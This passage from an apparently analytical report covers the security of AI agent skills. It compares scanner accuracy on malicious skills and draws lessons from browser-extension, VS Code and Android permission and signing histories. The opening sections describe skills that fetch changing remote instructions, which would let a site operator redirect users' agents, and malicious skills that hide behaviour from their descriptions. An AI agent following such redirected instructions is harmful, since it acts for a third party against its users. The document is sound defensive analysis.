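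Many ordinary skills also rely on outside instructions that could change. AIR scanned 142,836 published skills and found 17,822 of this kind, about one in eight, with 6.7 million installs in total. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill from the website Moltbook that regularly downloads new versions of its own instructions, which would let the site's operator redirect the agents of 1.5 million users. They recommend that developers put everything a skill needs inside its folder. A digest or signature would then cover the instructions as well, but developers would have to publish a new version whenever their documentation changed.

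The security company SafeDep demonstrated the same kind of attack through a software dependency with no fixed version. Authors can easily remedy this by naming an exact version, but nobody has an equally easy remedy for a web page that is supposed to stay up to date.

### The price of inspecting everything

If a format doesn't record what a skill is allowed to do, registries and companies have to inspect the skill's contents and guess what its author intended. For example, reading a password file is normal for a credential manager but theft for a calculator. JFrog's *Scanning AI Agent Skills* has a separate "suspicious" category for behaviour that could be harmless or malicious depending on context the scanner doesn't have. ESET's scan classified about eight skills as suspicious for each one it classified as malicious.

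Scanners that only match patterns raise mostly false alarms. Liu and colleagues found that none of those they tested was right more than 1.1% of the time, which is roughly 90 alarms for every malicious skill. Even their own first stage, which also used a language model, flagged 27 skills for each one they later confirmed as malicious. Running the skills and reviewing the results by hand removed nearly all of these errors, but few registries could do that for every submission. Most of the skills that set off alarms in the sandbox and then passed manual review were legitimate tools, such as credential managers and security-testing programs. If registries blocked whatever a scanner flagged, most of the harm would fall on the developers of such tools.

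More elaborate software does better. In tests on 200 skills, Wang and colleagues report that their system wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones, while five existing tools either missed many malicious skills or raised many false alarms. Across 150,108 skills, the system flagged only 620, far fewer than the roughly 7,500 false alarms that a 5% error rate would produce, so the harmless skills in the test were probably harder to judge than typical ones. Manual review confirmed 400 of the 620.

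Snyk's researchers report that their critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no false alarms on the 100 popular skills from skills.sh. The detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found those malicious skills by reviewing what their own software flagged. Any skill that the software missed entirely would not have been in the test.

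VirusTotal (2026) describes a plugin that checks files while an agent is working. Its optional blocking mode stops only exact copies of files already known to be malicious, and by default the agent continues if the service is unavailable. This design can avoid false alarms and rarely interrupts legitimate work, but it offers little protection against new attacks.

A required declaration would give scanners something to check a skill's behaviour against. In Liu and colleagues' study, 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73%) did something their public descriptions did not reveal, and the researchers consider comparing documentation with behaviour the most productive way to find such skills. The other 42 would have passed that comparison. Attackers could also start declaring everything their skills do. The scanner would then find no mismatch, but the user would at least see, for example, that a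 calculator was asking for network access.

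## Did declared permissions make browser extensions safer?

Mozilla let early Firefox extensions do anything the browser could do, and restricted them only after developers had written thousands. Google required extensions to declare their permissions in a manifest when it introduced Chrome's extension platform in 2009. Declared permissions made non-malicious extensions with security flaws less dangerous. They have been much less effective against malicious extensions, because many useful extensions need access to every website and a malicious one can request the same access.

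### Two starting points

An early Firefox extension had all the privileges of the person running the browser, so it could read and write any file and start other programs. Barth, Saxena and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 (88%) didn't need all these privileges. But 19 of the 25 (76%) used programming interfaces more powerful than their jobs required. For example, an extension might have saved its settings through an interface that could write to any file. If Mozilla had blocked that interface, the extension would have stopped working, even though it needed only a little storage.

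The paper is mainly about extensions written by well-meaning developers who aren't security experts. A malicious website could exploit a bug in one of these extensions to gain its access to the user's files. Barth and colleagues proposed a design to limit what an attacker could gain this way, and Google adopted it for Chrome.

Under this design, an extension can use sensitive browser features only if its manifest lists them. In the current version of Chrome's format, the manifest of an extension that saves recipes might look like this:

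```json
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["bookmarks"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://recipes.example/*"]
}
```

In browser manifests, a "host" is a website, not the application that loads the extension. Recipe Saver can change the user's bookmarks and read pages on one recipe site. If its code tries to read the browsing history, Chrome blocks it. An attacker who takes over the extension gets the same two abilities and can't request more.

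The design also splits each extension into two parts. Content scripts run inside web pages and have almost no privileges, while the core holds the permissions and doesn't deal with pages directly. Chrome keeps a content script's variables separate from the page's, so that a hostile page can't tamper with them.

### What the permissions achieved

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) reviewed 100 extensions by hand, the 50 most popular and 50 chosen at random. They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 extensions, and the popular ones were no safer than the rest.

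The separation between scripts and pages worked well, since only three extensions had a flaw in a content script. But 27 extensions had flaws that let an attacker take over the core and use all of its permissions. Most of these flaws involved unencrypted connections. Google Dictionary, for example, fetched definitions without encryption and inserted them into one of its core pages, so someone on the same public Wi-Fi network could have replaced a definition with code.

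How much damage an attacker could do then depended on what the extension had declared:

| What the attacker could reach | Extensions |
|---|---|
| Pages on every website | 12 |
| Private data such as browsing history, or particular sensitive websites | 8 |
| Particular websites without sensitive data, or nuisances such as notifications | 3 |
| Nothing that requires a permission | 4 |

Without a permission system, all 27 would have exposed every privilege the browser had. Permissions made a large difference for 15 of them but much less for the other 12, because those could access every website, including the user's email and bank.

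Carlini and colleagues expected careless developers to request too many permissions as well, but found no sign of this. The developers of the 27 vulnerable extensions requested permissions slightly less often than the others, though not significantly so in statistical terms. This is encouraging for agent formats because it suggests that people without security training can write a usable manifest if the software blocks whatever they leave out.

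Developers were much worse at following optional advice. In 31 extensions, at least one flaw came from ignoring one of two simple precautions, such as using an encrypted connection where one was available. Carlini and colleagues therefore argued for mandatory rules. Two bans on unsafe ways of loading scripts would have prevented 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. One of these bans would have broken 79% of the extensions, but their developers could have fixed them all without major changes.

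Google had begun to build a similar restriction as an option. From Chrome 18, it made the restriction compulsory for extensions that used new features. Old extensions kept working, and developers who wanted the new features had a reason to accept the rule. Companies that build agent hosts could do something similar by offering a new ability only to skills that declare permissions.

The study has two limits that matter for agents. Some Chrome extensions (1.4%) included native programs, which ran outside all of these protections, so Google reviewed them by hand. Scripts in a skill folder are in much the same position unless the host sandboxes them. Carlini and colleagues also left out malicious extensions, which they thought required "completely different tactics", such as warnings and security scans of the store.

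### How Mozilla made signing compulsory

Mozilla added signing to its existing extension system in response to malicious and unwanted extensions. According to Mozilla's *Introducing Extension Signing* (2015), extensions that changed people's homepages or inserted advertisements without consent had become very common. Mozilla could remotely disable an extension it knew about, but most of these extensions came from outside its official site, and their developers had learned to make them hard to find and block.

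From then on, Mozilla required its own signature on every extension. Developers could still distribute extensions from their own websites, but they had to upload each file to Mozilla first. Mozilla signed and returned files that passed automated checks. If a file failed, the developer could ask for a manual review.

Mozilla holds the key for this signature, unlike in the release-notes example, where the author holds it. The signature shows that Mozilla has checked a file, and Firefox needs to recognise only one signer. Signing also lets Mozilla revoke abusive extensions. Some commenters asked why Mozilla didn't accept ordinary certificates, as browsers do for websites. Another replied that anyone who pays can get a certificate, including the makers of unwanted but legal toolbars.

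Mozilla also planned to sign the latest reviewed version of every extension already listed on its site. Their developers did not have to do anything, so most of the extensions there were signed before Firefox began to require signatures. In terms of the earlier adoption formula, Mozilla raised *p* before it raised *q*. The work fell mainly on developers who distributed extensions themselves, and Mozilla's *The Case for Extension Signing* (2015) acknowledges that most of the feedback concerned this burden and the centralisation of control.

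Many users wanted a setting to turn off the signature check. Mozilla refused to keep one in ordinary versions of Firefox, because a malicious installer already running on the computer could also change it. People who wanted unsigned extensions could use the developer versions.

Mozilla first planned 12 weeks of warnings and then a complete block, but the timetable slipped. Mozilla (2016) reported that Firefox had required signatures by default since version 43, but that removal of the option to turn this requirement off had been postponed to version 46 to give developers more time. Mozilla removed the option in version 48, according to its *Add-on signing in Firefox*.

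| Firefox version | What changed |
|---|---|
| 40 (August 2015) | Firefox warned about unsigned extensions |
| 43 (December 2015) | Firefox disabled them unless the user changed a setting |
| 48 (2016) | The setting stopped working in release and beta versions |
| 53 (April 2017) | Mozilla stopped signing new extensions in the old format |
| 57 (November 2017) | Firefox loaded only extensions in the new format |

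### What Firefox 57 broke

Signing didn't restrict what an extension could do once Firefox had loaded it. In 2016, researchers demonstrated a malicious extension that did harm by calling the functions of other extensions. gHacks' *Firefox Cross-Extension vulnerability discovered* reports that it looked innocent and passed both automated and human review. Nine of the ten most popular extensions could be misused this way, as could more than 72% of a sample of 351. The attack worked only if the user had also installed a vulnerable extension, but given how popular some of them were, many users would have had one.

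By then Mozilla was already building a replacement, WebExtensions, a format with declared permissions that is largely compatible with Chrome's. Mozilla's *The Future of Developing Firefox Add-ons* announced the format in August 2015, along with the end of extensions based on XUL and XPCOM, the technologies Mozilla had used to build Firefox itself. Mozilla replied to the researchers that WebExtensions were not vulnerable to their attack (quoted in Loeb 2016).

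Security was only part of the reason Mozilla dropped its old extension system. The old extensions had complete access to Firefox's internal code, and some edited that code as it ran by searching for patterns in the text. Mozilla's engineers could break such an extension just by reformatting a function. They also wanted to split Firefox into several processes to make it faster and safer, but the change broke many extensions. Mozilla had put considerable resources into software to keep those extensions working, but that software was slow and unreliable. David Teller, a Mozilla engineer quoted in *Why Did Mozilla Remove XUL Add-ons?* (2020), later wrote that the burden of maintaining the old system had gradually killed any effort to make Firefox secure or fast.

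Some extension developers accepted part of this argument. In *Missing a rationale for WebExtensions*, Palant (2015), who developed the ad blocker Adblock Plus, agreed that the old technologies had become a burden and probably had to be replaced. But Palant had found Chrome's interfaces limiting and was puzzled that Mozilla wanted to copy them.

Mozilla used the signing requirement to close the old format. Under its *Add-ons/2017* plan, it stopped signing new extensions in that format from Firefox 53, so their number could no longer grow, but it still accepted updates to existing ones (Mozilla, 2017). Firefox 57 automatically disabled every old-format extension when a user upgraded, as a tester confirmed in Mozilla's bug tracker. Organisations that needed more time could use the extended-support version, Firefox 52, until August 2018. Mozilla told developers in *Legacy Add-on Support on Firefox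 ESR* (2017) that later versions would have no override.

Four months before the deadline, gHacks' *Firefox Add-ons WebExtensions State July 2017* (2017) counted 3,252 compatible add-ons out of 19,550, or about 17%. By August the count was 3,633, according to Fudzilla's *Firefox to stop supporting legacy add-ons*. Of 50 prominent add-ons that gHacks checked, seven were already compatible, five had compatible versions in development and seven would never be converted. gHacks couldn't determine the plans for the other 31.

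Some functions disappeared because the new format could not support them. Classic Theme Restorer, which brought back Firefox's older appearance, was one of the seven extensions that gHacks had ruled out. A commenter on Teller's explanation had used an extension to change the keyboard shortcut for moving between tabs, and still could not find a replacement three years later.

The count of listings overstates how bad the break was for most users. Many listings had few users or no active developer, and Mozilla's *Frequently asked questions* says the majority of the most popular extensions were compatible with Firefox 57. In the adoption formula, *p* is a share of installs rather than listings, so it was probably far higher than one in five.

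### Why Mozilla could impose the change

Mozilla made the only major browser that ran these extensions. It also ran the main registry and held the signing key. When it changed the rules in Firefox, most users received the change with the next update, and developers who wanted to keep the old format could move only to a few small offshoots of Firefox. Developers who already supported Chrome could adapt their existing code, so switching to the new format took them less work.

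Mozilla also had strong reasons of its own to replace the old system, which was delaying its engineers' other work. Declared permissions arrived as part of the replacement. If permissions had been the only benefit, Mozilla might not have disabled thousands of extensions. It had offered developers a safer, optional toolkit years earlier, but few adopted it. MCP's maintainers passed up a similar chance when they broke compatibility in July 2026.

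No organisation has this much control over Agent Skills. The foundation that hosts the format runs none of the major agents, and a company that builds an agent can change only its own.

### What Manifest V3 was for

Chrome already had permissions, but Google came to think they were too loose. By October 2018, the Chrome Web Store held more than 180,000 extensions, and nearly half of Chrome's desktop users had at least one, according to Google's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by Default* (2018). Google announced Manifest V3 to replace the manifest version it had introduced in 2012. Google's *Manifest V2 phase-out begins* lists the aims as better security, privacy, performance and trustworthiness, while protecting what extensions could already do.

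One change largely bars extensions from running code they download, so the code they run has gone through the store. Without this rule, a developer can pass review with harmless code and replace it later, much as AIR did with the web page that its agent skill depended on.

The disputed change affected ad blockers. Under Manifest V2, an ad blocker could use an interface called webRequest. Each time a page requested an image or script, Chrome sent the details to the extension and waited for it to allow or block the request. Manifest V3 replaces this with declarativeNetRequest, in which the extension gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, such as a rule to block every request to a particular advertising company. Chrome applies the rules itself, so the extension doesn't need to see the user's traffic.

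Raymond Hill, who develops the ad blocker uBlock Origin, wrote in January 2019 that if the new interface became the only option, uBlock Origin "can no longer exist" (comment forwarded to a mailing list by Giacomo, 2019). Google had set a limit of 30,000 rules, too few for EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses. Hill's more basic objection was that Google had built one filtering method into the browser, so nobody outside Google could invent a better one. Other ad blocker developers raised concerns about the new interface's limits in *Feedback from the ad blocking community on the proposed changes* (2019).

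Google made some concessions amid what Android Police (2019) described as public outcry and legal threats. It agreed to let extensions add rules while running. *Iterating on Manifest V3*, Google's reply to the criticism, also says that the company had no plans to stop extensions from observing web requests. A malicious extension could no longer use webRequest to block a request, but it could still record which sites the user visited. This weakens the privacy argument in Chromium Blog's *Web Request and Declarative Net Request* (2019), which defends the change as part of an effort to increase security and privacy. The new interface does let an honest ad blocker do much of its work with less access, but it doesn't force a dishonest one to give up any access.

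The loss for users seems to have been smaller than Hill feared. PrivacySavvy's *Google to Remove Support for Legacy Chrome Ad Blockers* describes a study that found little difference between ad blockers under Manifest V2 and V3, and in some cases the newer ones blocked more trackers. Average blocking rates don't settle Hill's complaint about future methods, though. Hill has refused to make a full Manifest V3 version of uBlock Origin but offers a reduced one, uBlock Origin Lite. Ad-blocking developers disagreed about the change. AdGuard's chief technology officer, Andrey Meshkov, praised the browser makers for listening and expected ad blockers to keep up, although Google chose that quotation for its own announcement, *Resuming the transition to Manifest V3*.

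### Eight years to replace a manifest

Google at first intended to stop running Manifest V2 extensions in January 2023. It postponed the date, suspended the timetable, and resumed it in November 2023 after adding features that developers had asked for. Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline* gives the main steps:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | The store stops accepting new public V2 extensions |
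| June 2022 | The store stops accepting new private ones |
| June 2024 | Test versions of Chrome start to warn users |
| October 2024 | Chrome starts to disable V2 extensions, but users can turn them back on |
| July 2025 | Users can no longer turn them back on |
| August 31, 2026 | Google removes the remaining V2 extensions from the store |

The store removal came almost eight years after the announcement, whereas Mozilla had made a more disruptive change in 27 months. Google probably took longer partly because it asked developers to give up abilities before it had finished the replacements, and each gap gave them grounds to ask for more time. Mozilla accepted larger losses. Google also gave businesses a longer exemption, until Chrome 139.

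Manifest V2 extensions stay installed in Chrome 138 or earlier but receive no updates, including security fixes. Android Authority points out that users can also move to Firefox, which still supports Manifest V2.

Google's decision affects other browsers because many companies build theirs on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. TechSpot reported in June 2026 that Chromium was about to drop its last support for Manifest V2, and that Edge and Opera users would lose it too, although Opera had said otherwise. Microsoft (2026) set out Edge's own move to Manifest V3 in August. A change to code that many hosts share can therefore raise *q* quickly, even if their companies never agree on a date. Agent hosts share much less code for loading skills, although many rely on the official MCP development kits.

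### Access to every site

The broadest ordinary permission in Chrome's format lets an extension read and change pages on all websites. Recipe Saver could request it by replacing the recipe site's address with `<all_urls>`. In an October 2018 announcement, quoted in 3DTested's *Google to Start Locking Down Chrome Extensions*, Google wrote that access to websites had led to "a broad range of misuse", both malicious and unintentional. From Chrome 70, released that month, users could limit an extension to chosen sites or have it ask each time.

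Google planned to go much further with Manifest V3. Howard (2020), in *A question about &lt;all_urls&gt; host permissions in MV3*, quotes its design document, under which extensions would be unable to request access to all sites. By default, an extension would see a page only when the user chose to run it there. For instance, an extension installed to check spelling in email would have no access to a banking site unless the user started it there.

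Google's plan to stop granting extensions access to websites at installation then weakened. In *Extensions platform vision*, Google treated the change as separate from Manifest V3 and expected it in early 2021. That July, the developer Jackie Han reported in *MV3 broad host permissions question* (2021) that Chrome still didn't make access to websites optional by default. Almost two years later, Vincent asked Google for an update in *Default host permission grants during installation* (2023). Google had said in 2020 that a future release would make the change, but in 2023 it was still talking about exploring the idea. Meanwhile, it kept moving developers to the new manifest, so they had to rewrite their extensions but didn't have to give up access to every site.

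A format can also push honest authors towards broad requests. In the discussion that Han joined, another developer wanted to ask for access to particular sites while the extension was running, because they couldn't know in advance which sites a user would need. The only method they could find was to list broad access in the manifest, which Chrome then granted at installation, giving the extension more access than the developer wanted.

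Access to every site is hard to withdraw because so many useful extensions depend on it. An ad blocker has to work on any site with advertisements, and a password manager on any site with a login. If Chrome refused all requests for this access, it would break these extensions. If it asked the user on every new site, people would soon approve the requests out of habit. As long as useful extensions commonly ask for every site, even a user who reads the request carefully can't distinguish them from a malicious extension that asks for the same access in its manifest.

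The permission also remains in place when an extension changes. In December 2024, attackers phished an employee of Cyberhaven, a data-security company, and used the access they gained to publish a malicious update to its Chrome extension that stole login data from users' browsers. Users had reason to trust the company, and browsers update extensions automatically. Chrome asks for consent again if a new version needs significant extra permissions, but an extension that can already read every site rarely needs any. A signature wouldn't have helped if the attackers could publish through the company's normal route to the store, as attackers could with TanStack's packages.

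Permissions in an agent format could end up the same way. Suppose the maintainers of Agent Skills added a line for network access that accepted either a list of addresses or the word "any". A web research skill would need "any", and authors of other skills might choose it to avoid maintaining a list. After a few years, hosts couldn't remove the option without breaking both kinds of skill. The maintainers could reduce this risk by including a middle option from the start, such as letting a skill request access to a new address while it runs. Chrome's developers had to wait for a workable version of runtime requests.

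### Visual Studio Code still has no permission model

Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, is closer to an agent host than a browser is, because its extensions work on a developer's files and often start other programs. Microsoft launched these extensions without declared permissions and hasn't added any since. Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, as of May 2026, says that the process that runs extensions has the same permissions as VS Code itself. An extension that formats code can therefore read the developer's private login keys and send them to any address.

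Users have for years asked for limits on what extensions can do. In June 2018, a GitHub user asked Microsoft to add permissions and a sandbox for extensions (PowerWeb5, *Extension Permissions, Security Sandboxing & Update Management Proposal*, 2018). By January 2025 the request had 62 comments and was still open. Mozilla's bug tracker contains a similar but much older request for Firefox, *Limited-privilege extensions*, whose original title complained that security on extensions was "seemingly non-existent". Mozilla provided a general solution only when it replaced Firefox's whole extension system.

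In the meantime, Microsoft relies mostly on its marketplace, where it scans extensions for malware and signs them. Mozilla had similar checks between 2015 and 2017, when Firefox verified who had approved an extension but let the extension do almost anything.

A permission list would also be harder to write for editor extensions than for browser extensions. A browser extension mostly deals with web pages, and the browser can control its access to them. An extension for a programming language may need to run a compiler, a debugger and the developer's own tests, which are ordinary programs with full access to the machine. As with the `programs` line in the release-notes manifest, a permission to start these programs would restrict little unless Microsoft also sandboxed the programs themselves.

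VS Code 1.112, released in March 2026, has a sandbox that can restrict which files and network addresses a local MCP server reaches, NT Compatible reports. Microsoft probably found this easier than sandboxing extensions because each server runs as a separate process, while extensions share one, and because far fewer people depended on MCP servers behaving in a particular way. The sandbox works on macOS and Linux but not yet on Windows. Users have to turn it on for each server by adding `"sandboxEnabled": true` to a configuration file, so the people most likely to be protected are those who already know that a server might be dangerous.

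## How did Android and iOS tighten permissions and identity after launch?

Android and iOS both launched with more protection than VS Code extensions have today, but of different kinds. Google released Android in 2008 with permissions that apps had to declare and the system enforced, but it let anyone publish under any name. Apple controlled who could publish iPhone apps and added most of its permission prompts later. Google changed Android's permission system in 2015, but new versions of Android didn't block apps built to avoid the change until eight years later. Google is only now requiring developers to prove who they are.

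### Permissions at installation

An Android app's manifest lists the permissions it requests. Android 2.2 defined 134 permissions, and *Android Permissions Demystified* (Felt, Chin and colleagues, 2011) describes the levels they fall into. "Normal" permissions cover nuisances, such as changing the wallpaper. "Dangerous" permissions cover actions that could do harm, such as reading the contact list or sending text messages. Android reserved the most powerful permissions, such as the one for deleting other apps, almost entirely for software that came with the phone.

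Each app ran under its own low-privilege user account and could open only its own files by default. To read the contact list, it had to send a request to a separate system program, which checked the app's permissions before responding. The operating system's kernel controlled network access in a similar way, so the limits also applied to native code, which Chrome's extension protections had not covered.

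Many companies make Android phones, and each could have enforced the permission list differently. *Permissions*, a chapter of Google's compatibility rules, prevents this: manufacturers must enforce every permission and may not omit or alter any. No such rule binds agent hosts, and `allowed-tools` does the reverse of a mobile permission, since it waives prompts instead of setting limits.

Before installing an app, the user saw its list of permissions and could accept all of them or cancel.

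Felt and colleagues built a tool to compare the permissions an app requested with those its code could use. About a third of the 940 apps they tested requested at least one permission they didn't need. More than half of those apps had only one extra permission, and 6% had more than four. The researchers also reviewed 40 apps by hand and agreed with the tool on 17 of the 18 it had flagged.

Most of the errors the researchers could explain came from developers' confusion about permissions. Google's documentation gave the permission requirements for 78 functions, while the researchers found 1,259 that needed a permission. Of the apps that requested camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which required no permission. Developers also had a reason to request extra permissions at the start, because Android didn't automatically install updates that requested more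 permissions than the previous version.

Enforcement probably also led developers to err toward requesting too many permissions, since omitting a needed one broke the app and adding an unnecessary one had no visible effect. Better documentation could have prevented many of the extra requests, and designers of a permission list for skills could avoid some of the same confusion by publishing a tool that suggests the right entries.

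### Few users read the list

*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions when they last installed an app. In the laboratory, the researchers asked people to install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning permissions. Of the 24 people they counted, four looked at the permissions list, ten knew such lists existed but didn't look, and ten had never noticed them. The laboratory sample was small, but the result matches the survey.

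Few people understood the list either. Of the 302 people who answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, eight (3%) got all three right. The average score was 21%. Some questions had several correct options, and people had to select all of them to get the question right. Just over half of the answers included at least one correct option.

Some of the wording was misleading. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and 32% of those asked about it thought the permission let an app charge their credit card. Even the researchers learned only after writing their question about the camera permission that any app could view or edit the photo library without a permission.

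About 90% of apps triggered a permission warning, so people saw warnings constantly. Three laboratory participants said they had stopped reading them. But a fifth of the participants could describe a specific time they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions. Felt and colleagues suggested that such users could protect others by writing reviews. In the survey, 71% of respondents said they had read reviews before their last installation.

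As with Chrome extensions, the enforced permission list still limited the damage from flawed apps, but it could stop an app that openly asked for too much only if someone read the list and objected. For agent skills, a registry's reviewer or a company's security team could do that.

### Runtime permissions and how apps avoided them

Android 6.0, released on October 5, 2015, began requiring apps to ask for dangerous permissions while running. Apps must still list those permissions in their manifests. A user can refuse a request and keep using the app, or grant it and revoke the permission later. Before this change, users had to uninstall an app to revoke a permission, according to *Runtime Permission Issues in Android Apps* (2021).

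Users can also judge a request more easily when it comes up during a task. If a map app asks for the user's location just after they press a button to find their position, the reason is obvious. From the second request onwards, the dialog offered a "Don't ask again" option, according to Google's advice to developers (2015).

Existing apps weren't written to cope with a refusal. To avoid breaking them, Google relied on a number already in the manifest, `targetSdkVersion`, which records the Android version the developer built the app for. If an app targeted 23 (Android 6.0) or higher, the new rules applied. If it targeted 22 or lower, Android granted everything at installation, as before. Users could still revoke an old app's permissions, but Samsung Knox's *Android M permissions* warns that this could break the app.

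Google had used target versions this way for years, so apps that targeted old versions also went without other security improvements. Mutchler, Safaei and colleagues (2016), in *Target Fragmentation in Android Apps*, examined 60,086 free apps collected in December 2015 and found that 93% targeted an outdated version. A high figure is to be expected when Android 6.0 was only two months old, but the apps' targets were 686 days behind on average, and 79% of the apps were already out of date when their developers uploaded them.

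Users couldn't easily avoid such apps, because the Google Play store didn't show the target version. About 8% of the apps had no valid target version. Android treated these as targeting the oldest version they claimed to support, so an app that left out its target usually faced looser restrictions.

Many developers kept the old target even while maintaining their apps. Taylor, Beresford and Martinovic (2017), in *Intra-Library Collusion*, found that about 60% of apps with more than a million downloads still targeted API level 22 or lower. Developers had updated 64% of these after Android 6.0 came out, on average almost a year later, so abandoned apps explain only about a third of the holdouts. Taylor et al. concluded that many developers had little incentive to support runtime permissions. This is plausible, because the change meant extra work and let users refuse data that the app had previously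 received automatically.

Attackers had a stronger reason to keep targeting old API levels. *Expanding target API level requirements* (Cunningham, 2019) reports that more than 95% of the spyware Google detected outside its store deliberately targeted API level 22 or lower. A spyware author only had to write 22 instead of 23 in the manifest to get every permission at installation, even on a new phone.

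### Eight years to close the gap

Google closed this route in stages:

| In effect from | Rule | How an app could still avoid runtime permissions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Android 6.0 applies runtime permissions to apps that target it | Target an older version |
| August 2018 | New apps on Google Play must target Android 8.0 or later | Already be on Play, or come from elsewhere |
| November 2018 | Updates on Play must do so too | Never be updated, or come from elsewhere |
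| 2019 | Google's malware scanner warns about newly released apps with old targets, whatever their source | Persuade the user to ignore the warning |
| November 2022 | Play hides apps with outdated targets from new users on newer phones | Come from elsewhere |
| 2023 | Android 14 refuses to install apps that target anything older than Android 6.0 | Run on an older phone, or be installed before the upgrade |

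The first store rule took effect almost three years after Android 6.0. Google announced it in December 2017 and said the minimum target would rise every year (Cunningham, 2017, *Improving app security and performance on Google Play for years to come*). Once they had to comply, developers responded quickly, and Cunningham reported the following February that more than 150,000 apps had added support for runtime permissions during 2018.

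In China, Huawei, Xiaomi, Tencent and other companies that run major app stores outside Google's control also planned to require in 2019 that apps target Android 8.0.

Play began restricting unmaintained apps four years later, under a rule announced in *Expanding Play's Target Level API Requirements to Strengthen User Security* (Vitaldevara, 2022). It stopped offering an app to new users if the app targeted a version of Android more than about two years out of date and their phone ran a newer version than the target. People who had already installed the app from Play could still use and reinstall it, and developers could ask for a six-month extension.

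Google announced the final step in February 2023, according to Vumetric's *Android 14 to block malware from abusing sensitive permissions* (2023). Google's *Behavior changes* explains that Google did this because some malware targeted version 22 to avoid runtime permissions. Apps already on a phone stay there when the owner upgrades to Android 14, and a developer can override the block with a command from a connected computer. Bayton's *Android 14 minimum SDK* notes that Android 15 raised the minimum target to Android 7.0 and Android 16 left it there.

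Google applied each rule first to developers who were still publishing, and to old apps only when fewer people depended on them. It could do this because Android's manifest already had a version number and Google ran both the operating system and its main store, but the process still took eight years.

The Agent Skills format has no version number. If its maintainers added one, a malicious author could omit it so that a new skill would be treated as an old one, much as spyware authors targeted Android API level 22 to avoid runtime permission prompts.

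Runtime permissions also left a weakness because Android grants them to the whole app, including any code from advertising companies that the developer has added. If several apps on a phone contain the same advertising code, the company that supplies it could combine what it learns from each. Taylor and colleagues found that 57.6% of the 30,444 phones they studied had at least one shared component that could get more access this way than through any single app. They didn't show that any company was doing this.

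### What a self-signed certificate proves

Android has always required a signature on every app. The developer creates both the key and its certificate, so the certificate is called self-signed. Nobody checks the name on the certificate, so anyone can make one that names a well-known bank.

The signature is still useful after the first installation. If a user has installed their bank's app, signed with the bank's key, Android checks that the signature on any update comes from the same key holder and refuses the update if it doesn't. An attacker therefore can't replace the app with an altered copy or use a fake update to reach its stored data. But if the attacker offers a fake banking app to someone who doesn't have the real one, the phone has no earlier key to check it against, and the fake installs normally.

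The certificate therefore proves that the same key signed both versions, but not who the developer is. A host could protect skills in the same way, without a central authority, by remembering the key that signed the first version. This wouldn't have stopped the July 2026 campaign on skills.sh, because the attackers controlled the cloned skills from the start and could have signed every version with the same key.

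Attackers gain nothing by deleting the signature, because Android won't install an unsigned app. Most package registries, by contrast, made signing optional.

In 2018, Google began adding a small record to each app on Play to show that Play distributed the file. As with Mozilla's signing of existing extensions, developers didn't have to do anything. The record doesn't identify who wrote the app.

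### The developer verification programme

In August 2025, Google announced that developers would have to verify their identity and register their apps, including those they distribute outside Google Play. The first stage took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It covers apps from seven participating stores, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, on certified devices with Android 7 or later, according to *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026).

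From January 2027, more than 18 years after Android's launch, Google will extend the programme to every country. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that it will begin with the same seven stores and add all other sources over several months. These sources include direct downloads from websites, which Android users call sideloading.

Google says registered apps already account for over 99% of Android installs worldwide. In the earlier adoption formula, that puts *p* above 0.99 before most countries begin enforcement, so few installs should break. But the figure is weighted toward popular apps, so it is a poor guide to how many small developers have yet to register. If someone gets most of their apps from an independent store, many of those apps could be in the remaining 1%.

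Opponents have organised a campaign called Keep Android Open, which objects that developers will have to pay Google a fee, accept its terms, provide government identification, show evidence of their private signing key and list all their app identifiers. The campaign believes these requirements will end the freedom to write an app and share it without Google's approval. Keep Android Open reports that F-Droid, an independent store for open-source apps, calls the programme an "existential threat". Stores like F-Droid depend on outside developers, and if some of those developers refuse to register, users will lose the normal way to install those developers' apps.

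Google has made several concessions. Students and hobbyists can get an account that requires no fee or government ID and lets them share apps with up to 50 devices. Google has also published a guide for people who maintain apps on open-source registries. For everyone else, it says registering an app takes less than ten minutes.

Users can still install unregistered apps through what Google calls an advanced flow. They turn on a setting in the developer options, confirm their identity to the phone, restart it and wait 24 hours. They can then allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Installing apps from a connected computer with Google's developer tool requires no wait. Matthew Forsythe, who manages Android app safety at Google, told developers that the flow lets experienced users accept the risk while keeping "critical guardrails in place against social engineering scams", Pogorelec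 reports.

The wait is meant to counter scams in which a caller pressures someone into installing an app immediately. Unlike Mozilla with unsigned extensions, Google has kept an override but made it slow. That seems a reasonable compromise for such scams, though it would do less against a scammer who calls back the next day.

The campaign claims on its home page that Google will block every unregistered app "with no opt-out". This is wrong for users, who can use the advanced flow. It is closer to the truth for developers, who must either register or ask their users to go through that flow if they need to reach more than 50 devices. Keverenge also mentions a poll in which 82% of respondents thought the new process was overkill or made Android less open. The respondents were readers of a website for Android enthusiasts, who are probably more likely than most people to sideload apps.

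Two months of enforcement in four countries is too short to judge whether the programme reduces fraud. A verified developer can still publish malware. The main benefit should be that a banned developer needs a new identity to return, where before a new key was enough.

### Apple's review and later prompts

When Apple opened the App Store in 2008, it required developers to enrol, issued their signing certificates and reviewed their apps. iPhones ran only software signed under Apple's authority. Someone who wanted to distribute a fake banking app had to get it past Apple's reviewers from an account that Apple could close. Apple could use the same controls to reject legitimate apps, whose developers had no other ordinary way to reach iPhone users.

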